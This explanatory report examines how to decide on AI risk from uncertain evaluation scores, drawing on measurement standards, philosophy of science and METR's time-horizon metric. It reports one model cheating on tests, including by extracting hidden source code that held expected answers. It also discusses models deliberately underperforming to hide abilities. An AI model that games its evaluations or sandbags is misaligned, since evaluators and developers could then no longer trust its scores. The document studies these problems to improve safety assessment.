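If the score is between 33.4% and 56.6%, the developer can't call the model either safe or dangerous. This range extends much further below the threshold than above it, so the developer needs a score much further from the threshold to call the model safe than to call it dangerous.

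Adding tasks would do little to lower the upper bound for the model that scored 38%. To bring it down to 50%, the developer would need a standard error of about 1.2 points, which would take roughly 1,600 tasks. Improving elicitation would be a better approach. If a serious effort left the score at 38% and convinced the evaluators that at most 5 points were still missing, the upper bound would fall to 49.6%. But if the same effort raised the score to 43% and up to 5 points could still be missing, the upper bound would stay at 54.6%, because 5 of the points the evaluators suspected were missing would have turned out to be real.

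The 95% in these bounds refers only to random error. The 10-point allowance is a judgement, and if the true shortfall is 20 points, the bound is wrong. An allowance based on past improvements in prompting doesn't cover a model that fails on purpose.

The 60% score also establishes the danger only if nothing has inflated it. If leaked answers might have added up to 7 points, the lower bound falls to 46.4% and the matter is unresolved again. Evaluators therefore need two separate allowances, *L* for everything that might have lowered the score and *H* for everything that might have raised it. With standard error SE, they can rule the danger out if

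*s* + *L* + 1.645 × SE < *T*,

and establish it if

*s* − *H* − 1.645 × SE ≥ *T*.

Evaluators usually know only how large each distortion could be, not its exact size, so a single net figure isn't enough. If one distortion could lower a score by up to 10 points and another could raise it by up to 7, the true score could be anywhere from 7 points below the measured score to 10 points above it.

None of this helps if 50% is the wrong threshold. JCGM 106 treats limits as fixed, but notes that in food safety and environmental protection the limits themselves may be uncertain, because the consequences of a wrong decision are hard to foresee. It treats this separately from measurement uncertainty. The same problem is serious for AI. The laboratory trial described earlier found no clear benefit to novices from models that beat experts on written questions, so a threshold based on written questions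 could be far too low. It could also be too high for other users, such as a trained biologist who needs help with only one step.

### What a mistake costs

The developer still has to decide what to do about the model that scored 38%. It could test again, but if it can't wait, it should compare the consequences of the two possible mistakes. A false alarm means protecting against a danger that doesn't exist, which delays the release and blocks some legitimate uses. A miss means releasing a dangerous model without enough protection.

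Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Treating the model as dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and treating it as safe has an expected cost of *pM*. The first is lower when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should treat the model as dangerous whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/20, or 5%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%.

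To use the rule, the evaluators have to turn their doubts about elicitation into a probability. Suppose they had no strong expectation before the test and consider every shortfall from 0 to 10 points equally likely. The probability that the model can really complete at least half of the tasks is then about 8%. Two developers who agree about all the evidence can still reach opposite decisions. One that considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm has a cut-off of 5% and should add the protections, while one that considers it 9 times as bad has a cut-off of 10% and should not.

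The 8% depends heavily on the assumption about elicitation. The probability would be about 0.1% if the evaluators had missed nothing and about 31% if they had missed the full 10 points. Evaluators who publish only the 8% hide this range from the people making the decision.

Choosing a confidence level implies a judgment about how much worse one kind of error is than the other, even if that judgment is never stated. Ruling a danger out at 95% confidence is right if a miss is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the level should be 99%, and the highest score that could rule the danger out would fall from 33.4% to 30.7%. By the same arithmetic, police who want to be 99.9% sure before writing a ticket are acting as though a wrongful ticket were 999 times as bad as letting a speeding driver go.

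The rule requires numbers for harms that people may not want to quantify, and nobody can estimate *M* for a catastrophe to within a factor of ten. But a rough estimate is sometimes enough. If the probability of danger is 8%, the developer should add protections whenever *M* is more than 11.5 times *F*, so someone who is sure that *M* is at least 50 times *F* doesn't need an exact figure.

### Who sets the costs

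JCGM 106 leaves the choice of limits to business or policy and does not address how to make it. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists should have any part in that choice.

In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that how sure we need to be before we accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Lusk and Elliott illustrate this with an inspector who judges a batch of belt buckles from a sample. Weak evidence that the buckles are sound may be enough if they will hold up trousers, but not if they will hold people in their seats during a car crash. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much risk of error to tolerate, and Rudner thought this required a value judgement.

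Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that a scientist often can't know what others will do with a hypothesis. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child against polio and a vet deciding about a monkey face very different consequences if they are wrong, so no single decision to accept "this vaccine is free from active virus" can serve both. This is a strong objection to a general verdict such as "the model is safe", because a hospital and a games company might both read it and they can tolerate different amounts of error.

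Evaluators could respond by reporting a probability and leaving the decision to someone else. Gregor Betz, whom Lusk and Elliott count among the defenders of value-free science, wants scientists to keep to questions of truth, partly to protect democratic institutions. On this view, a testing team that quietly chose a strict standard would be making policy without a mandate.

But researchers can make value judgements before they have any probability to report. Heather Douglas showed this in 2000 using the example of experiments on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in animals. Researchers have to choose a statistical significance level and decide how to classify unclear evidence. If their choices produce more false negatives, dioxins look less harmful and may be regulated too little, which harms public health, while more false positives can lead to too much regulation,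 which burdens industry.

AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide whether a partly correct protocol counts as a success, or whether to allow 5 or 10 points for weak elicitation. They can reduce their own influence by reporting results under several assumptions, such as the 0.1%, 8% and 31% above, but some influence remains because they choose which assumptions to report.

Lusk and Elliott propose writing the purpose into the hypothesis. A regulator would ask whether the finding that dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals is adequate for setting federal rules that protect health, rather than simply whether it is true. A chemical company screening a new process would ask whether the finding is adequate for meeting its own environmental goals. The two answers can differ without contradiction. This deals with Jeffrey's objection, and it suits AI evaluation well because people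 can check and dispute a claim such as "38% is low enough to release the model without extra protections."

Judging a finding by its adequacy for a purpose doesn't settle who decides how much each error matters, because somebody still has to decide how likely success must be before the finding counts as adequate. Lusk and Elliott acknowledge that critics could raise Rudner's argument again here. They suggest that people might write this standard into the hypothesis too, which would at least make it public.

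A slow assessment can also do harm, even if it is accurate. California once tried a faster method of assessing toxic chemicals that produced slightly more false positives and false negatives than the usual one. Kevin Elliott and Daniel McKaughan argued that the faster method could still protect people better, because harmful chemicals stayed on the market while they waited for the slow assessment. The argument applies to an AI model that is already in use, because people are exposed to it during testing. It is much weaker before release, when the developer can hold the model back until the slow test is finished.

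*The Benchmark Trap* argues that the people who decide how to evaluate AI systems also build them and benefit when others adopt them, while the interests of less powerful researchers, developers and consumers are poorly represented. It treats the choice of which errors to accept as a value judgement that benchmarks make look objective. For example, the choice of metric can lead people to ignore rare cases of a disease.

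The cost rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, but nine-tenths of the harm from a miss falls on people outside the company. A developer that counted only its own losses would treat a miss as 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Its cut-off would rise from 5% to about 34%, so it would release the model with an 8% chance of danger without extra protections, even though nobody had falsified a result or misread the evidence.

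*The Benchmark Trap* recommends that regulators create places where the people affected can deliberate about evaluations and contest decisions. The paper covers benchmarks in general and gives no method for turning such discussions into a threshold. The people affected would also disagree with one another, since a patient waiting for a new drug may lose a great deal from a false alarm. Still, a regulator could hear their views and set the threshold before anyone knows the score, which would make it harder for a developer to choose a convenient one afterwards.

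### Accreditation and context of use

Some institutions already require a separate decision about whether a test is good enough for a particular use. The US Department of Defense relies on simulations when real trials would be too dangerous or expensive, and it assesses them in three steps. Verification checks that programmers built the simulation as intended. Validation checks how accurately it represents the world for its intended uses. AcqNotes' *Verification, Validation and Accreditation* describes the third step, accreditation, as an official certification that a simulation is "acceptable for use for a specific purpose".

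Accreditation, the last step, matters most here because a validation study can't determine whether the remaining error is acceptable. For example, a simulation might overstate a missile's hit rate by 5 percentage points. An agency could accredit the simulation for choosing which trials to run, but not for showing that the missile meets an 80% requirement when the simulated rate is 82%, since the actual rate would be 77%.

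The current general instruction, from DoD (2024), replaced one from 2009. A separate manual, DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers simulations that support realistic trials of weapons and replaces memoranda dating back to 2002. According to undated guidance from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees such trials, the test agency that wants to use a simulation sets the criteria for accepting it and does its own assessment for that use. DOT&E must agree to the plan before the agency carries it out. The simulation's builders therefore don't make the final decision on whether it is good enough.

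Medical regulators have a similar idea. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for judging computer models of medical devices. *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) defines the standard's two main terms. A model's credibility is how far the available evidence justifies trusting its predictions. Its context of use is the role and scope of the model in answering a particular question.

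The required evidence grows with the risk, which under V&V 40 depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A simulation of a heart valve might help engineers choose which of five sizes to test in the laboratory. If it is wrong, they lose some time. To replace the laboratory test with the same simulation, the manufacturer needs much stronger evidence, because an error could harm a patient.

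The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its advice on this standard. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends a framework in which risk guides the assessment. According to the consultancy RegDesk, manufacturers should judge whether a model is adequate both before and after the study that tests it. Before the study, they judge whether the planned evidence would be enough, and afterwards they judge whether the actual evidence is. A manufacturer that judges only afterwards can more easily persuade itself that whatever it found is sufficient.

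The FDA guidance does not set a specific level of credibility, according to the agency's slides, so companies and reviewers still have to judge each case. FDA observes that companies often fail to explain clearly why their models are credible for the context of use, which is also a common fault in AI evaluation. The guidance covers only models built from physical or biological principles, and MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that it does not apply to standalone machine-learning models.

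That exclusion need not prevent a similar approach in AI evaluation, where the test stands in for real behaviour as the simulated heart valve stands in for a real one. A developer could state the test's context of use, such as "the only evidence for releasing the model without protections" or "one of four reasons to investigate further", and hold the test to a higher standard in the first case.

### Treating an unresolved danger as real

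AI developers act on unresolved results by applying the protections for a higher level of danger when they can't rule that level out. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities has a High level for cybersecurity and, above it, a Critical level. As a precaution, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, the first time it had launched a model at that level. In August it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical and planned to limit access to the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

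The August decision corresponds to the score of 38%. OpenAI acted before it had established the danger, which makes sense if missing a real danger would do far more harm than a few weeks of delay. Acting early also reduced the harm that a distorted test could do, because the controls would already have been in place if the tests had underestimated Astra.

A precautionary label is less informative than one based on an established danger. "High" could mean that a model has shown the ability or that nobody could rule it out, and someone counting High models to track progress would mix the two. Developers can avoid this by publishing the reason with the level. "Cannot rule out" is also vague about probability, since it could describe a model with a 1% chance of being dangerous or one with a 30% chance. Without a stated cut-off, outsiders can't check whether a developer holds a model it is eager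 to sell to the same standard as its other models.

Precaution can also become automatic if a test is inconclusive for every leading model. The developer then applies the higher level of protection whatever the score, so the test no longer affects the decision. This may be acceptable for a while, but once the protections become expensive, the developer has a reason to declare the next model safe on weak evidence. The remedy is a test with harder tasks or stronger elicitation, so that some results could still lead to the lower level.

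In weapons testing, someone other than the developer decides whether a test is good enough to rely on, but AI evaluation mostly lacks this separate decision. Companies often choose the threshold, run the tests and interpret the results themselves. Outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models, but that is different from certifying that a test is good enough for a release decision. Weapons testing isn't fully independent either, since one department both buys the weapons and accredits the simulations. But different people within that department make those decisions, and an AI company could copy this separation without waiting for a regulator.

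AI evaluators also have no model of known ability with which to check a test of dangerous abilities, as a grocer can check a scale with a certified 1-kilogram weight. They could make a rough substitute by measuring a model's ability, training it to hide that ability, and asking a second team to recover it. If the model first completed 70% of the tasks and the second team got it to complete 64%, the team would have missed 6 percentage points. Ten such trials on different models would give evaluators some evidence for setting an allowance they would otherwise have to guess, although a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to recover than one nobody has found yet.

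## One measurement judged for four uses: METR's time horizon

People base very different decisions on METR's time horizon. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, researchers and Wall Street investors study its chart for signs that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, and AI companies have competed to outdo one another's scores. METR has also used it to argue that particular models are not yet dangerous. An error that hardly matters for one of these uses can make the measurement unsuitable for another.

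### From timed people to one number

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run AI models on the same tasks, and work out the task length, in human working time, at which each model has a 50% success rate. That length is the model's 50% time horizon.

The version in use since January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and gives them much the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in 2 hours and another in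 8 counts as 4 hours long. Each model attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

Let *t* be the human time for a task and *h* the model's 50% horizon. METR assumes that the probability of success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length:

*P*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that best fit the model's passes and failures, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

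In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) tried to correct the misreading that the horizon is how long a model can work on its own. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

### What the headline number hides

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures are enough to recover the slope. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so

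β = ln 4/(log₂ 289 − log₂ 27) = 1.386/3.42 ≈ 0.41.

Each time the length of a task doubles, the odds of success fall by about a third. The curve gives these probabilities:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, passing through 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes. A manager who needs four out of five results to be right can't give the model tasks that take a person longer than about half an hour, yet the model would still finish a third of the tasks that take a person two working days. If the curve of success rate against task length were twice as steep, the 50% horizon would be the same but the 80% horizon would be 88 minutes.

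A model's chance of success varies widely among tasks near its horizon, rather than being about even on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but considers this way of measuring difficulty a flawed premise.

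### Distortions that METR acknowledges

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the original paper's list of differences: a program must be able to score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few penalize mistakes. The people and models tested also start with no knowledge of the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours, rather than to what someone who knows the code could do. Even within METR's set, models did worse on the messier tasks. These differences make the horizon too long as an estimate of the ordinary work models can do.

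Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more. A METR researcher, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the team made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. For the best models, the error bars are now too wide. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

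Many of the human times are estimates too. METR (2026) had no measured time for 26 of the 31 longest tasks. Its later analysis suggests that four in five of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. These errors are random for any single task, but they distort the horizon because the tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose estimates were too high. The same effect made the ImageNet photographs that looked easiest to recognise seem easier than they were. The best models' horizons are therefore too long. Correcting them might cut them by 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

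The horizon also depends on the choice of curve. In March 2026 METR removed a mistaken term from its calculation that had made every curve slightly too flat, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. While explaining the correction, METR (2026) described how a model could do strictly better on the tasks and receive a lower 50% horizon, which is the headline score. Under a logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail a two-minute task, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve and lengthen the 50% horizon. Changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, but almost doubled its 80% horizon to over two hours.

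### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated Sol's horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
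| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven working weeks.

As in the cybersecurity tests described earlier, counting cheating as failure probably makes Sol look less able than it is, and counting it as success makes it look more able. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three results a robust measurement.

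METR had already reported in February that the 1.1 tasks were nearly saturated. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), based on tests of publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks address the shortage of tasks at the top of the old range, but it is still necessary to ask what a given horizon is for.

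### Four declared uses

The table applies to horizons from the 1.1 tasks, which remain the basis of most published figures and forecasts.

| Use | Inference | Distortion that matters most | Likely direction | Tolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking progress | The length of software task that models can complete doubles every few months | Errors that grow as models near the longest tasks | Recent progress looks too fast | Yes over several years, no over a few months |
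| Comparing two current models | The model with the longer horizon is more capable | Cheating rules and single tasks that affect models unequally | Either, depending on the model | Only if the gap is very large |
| Forecasting job automation | AI can do a job once its horizon matches the job's tasks | Tidy tasks that need little context | Forecast dates are too early | No, except to reject the earliest dates |
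| Ruling out dangerous autonomy | The horizon is too short for the model to do dangerous work | Ability that the test missed, and rare successes | Danger looks too small | No longer, for the leading models |

### Tracking the rate of progress

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the trend. Suppose the people METR timed took three times as long as real experts. A true rise from 1 hour to 4 would appear as a rise from 3 hours to 12, but both are two doublings. For the trend, this answers much of Witkin's complaint that METR relied on a small, biased sample of people. It also explains why METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), could be unsure of any particular horizon but fairly confident of one to four doublings a year.

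Errors near the top of the range, by contrast, mainly affect the newest models. Lee gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 4.7 months. Reducing the 12-hour estimate by 30% would lengthen that doubling time only slightly, to 5.0 months. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 alone, the same reduction would lengthen the doubling time from 3 months to 4. An apparent acceleration in that half-year could therefore be a measurement error.

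Critics add that a year of the trend can depend on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the original set, and the leading models' horizons were in that range for most of 2025. The topics of the tasks are public, so a company could improve its score by training on similar material, perhaps unintentionally, and make progress look faster than it was. This possibility is a good reason to distrust the slope over one year, but such training could hardly produce a rise in the horizon from 4 minutes to 12 hours.

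The result also applies only to the kind of task METR measures. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends, from different starting levels, in other areas including self-driving and computer use. The weak results on tasks that require judgement are a reason not to assume that every ability grows at the same rate.

### Comparing two current models

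On the original tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 162 minutes, compared with 289 minutes for Opus 4.5. But METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, which includes Opus 4.5's horizon.

Overlapping confidence intervals make comparisons between models look slightly less precise than they are. METR calculates each model's interval separately, although the models attempt the same tasks. If the set happens to contain unusually easy long tasks, every model's horizon rises, and much of that error would cancel in a direct comparison. METR could estimate the difference between two models more precisely by using the same resampled tasks for both.

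That would not help with errors that affect one model more than the other. Leaving out the publicly available tasks changes most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, because it did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and the model is strong at similar work elsewhere, so the high scores may be genuine. The comparison with Sol still depends on these tasks and on how METR treats cheating. Under METR's standard rule, Opus 4.6 is slightly ahead, at 12 hours to Sol's 11.3. It is probably behind if METR counts only private tasks or discards Sol's cheating attempts.

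The 80% horizons are of limited help to a buyer who cares about reliability, because they depend on the slope fitted to each model's results. METR found that a single slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each, so part of any difference between two models' slopes is probably noise. The horizon can distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-5, but it is too imprecise for choosing between the two best current models.

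### Forecasting when jobs can be automated

Using the time horizon to forecast when AI will be able to do a day's or a week's work requires what the philosophers of benchmarking Freiesleben and Zezulka call extrapolation and conceptualization, as well as a good measurement. The forecaster must assume that a horizon of 8 hours means a day's work, that 40 hours means a week's, and that a trend line gives the date for each. METR rejects this inference on its tracker page. A professional's eight hours of work rely on context that the test withholds, most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Project maintainers' rejection of much code that had passed automated tests also counts against the inference.

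Companies have begun to publish figures on how large the gap might be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's real research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models.

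In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam derives 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google from such data. He calculates that METR-style estimates for current models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Those estimates are extrapolated from Epoch's Capabilities Index rather than based on tests by METR, so the extrapolation may account for part of the gap.

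If the gap were a constant 33-fold, it would delay a forecast by about five doublings, which is 20 months at one doubling every four months or 35 months at one every seven. Naam argues that the delay is longer because real-world horizons are also growing more slowly. OpenAI's published figures only partly support his argument. A curve of METR's form through the two October figures, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The March figures give 51 minutes and 13 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely grew.

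A curve drawn through two points is very rough, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve. Still, the calculation shows that a forecast can depend on the reliability a job requires. An engineer who checks every result might accept 50% reliability, but few employers would accept it from a payroll clerk. Other direct tests also cast doubt on early forecast dates. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

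The time horizon has one legitimate use here, as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of AI replacing workers, because the direction of the distortion is fairly clear. If models can't yet complete tidy week-long programming tasks, they probably can't do a programmer's messy ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this argument in 2025, when many readers took METR's trend as proof that AI would replace most workers within five years. It argued that the study otherwise provided little evidence about whether that would happen.

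### Ruling out dangerous autonomy

For this use, overestimating a model's ability is safer than underestimating it. If tidy tasks make a model look more capable than it would be in the real world, a short horizon is even more reassuring. The main concern is that the test will miss ability because elicitation was weak, the model cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, or the model deliberately underperformed.

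METR used the horizon reasonably in November 2025, when it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was unlikely to automate AI research or to copy itself and survive without human control. Even the top of the interval was under six hours, which was far enough below a dangerous level to work like a score outside the guard band. METR also argued that the model was an incremental step from GPT-5, with no important change in its training or in what it could access.

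Sol's result leaves no such room, because even with the cheating attempts discarded, the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. That conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI, the developer, supplied the other scores, and the trend can't reveal a model that departs from it, which is the case a safety test most needs to catch. METR also worked under an agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, and it asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

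The 50% level is poorly suited to assessing danger. An agent that can try repeatedly may need to succeed only once, so the length of task a model completes one time in ten would be more relevant. For Opus 4.5, the fitted curve puts that length at about 206 hours. This figure is an extrapolation, because no task in METR's set is longer than 30 hours. Repeated attempts may also all fail in the same way. But a developer can't rule out rare successes on long tasks using a test that doesn't include them.

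A very long horizon does not establish the danger either, since tidy tasks and successful cheating can both produce one. METR has therefore turned to evidence closer to the feared outcome. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one new measure, the budget at which spending on an AI agent and spending on human researchers yield the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is the better value. On a public contest to train a small language model faster, the estimated budgets for six models were between $0 and $3,300, although the human costs behind these figures are very uncertain.

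METR's researchers also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, studying internal test scores and interviewing staff. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports their estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help. Anthropic's threshold for stronger precautions is the point where its AI makes two years of progress possible in one. The range extends well to either side of that threshold, so the study could not establish whether Anthropic had reached it.

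This evidence concerns actual research rather than a substitute, but outsiders can't check most of it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts because competitors could have used them. Critics can at least find the faults in a public test with known distortions, as they did with the 14 tasks. For a decision about safeguards, Anthropic could give a second independent team access to the same unredacted data and publish whether that team reached the same estimate.
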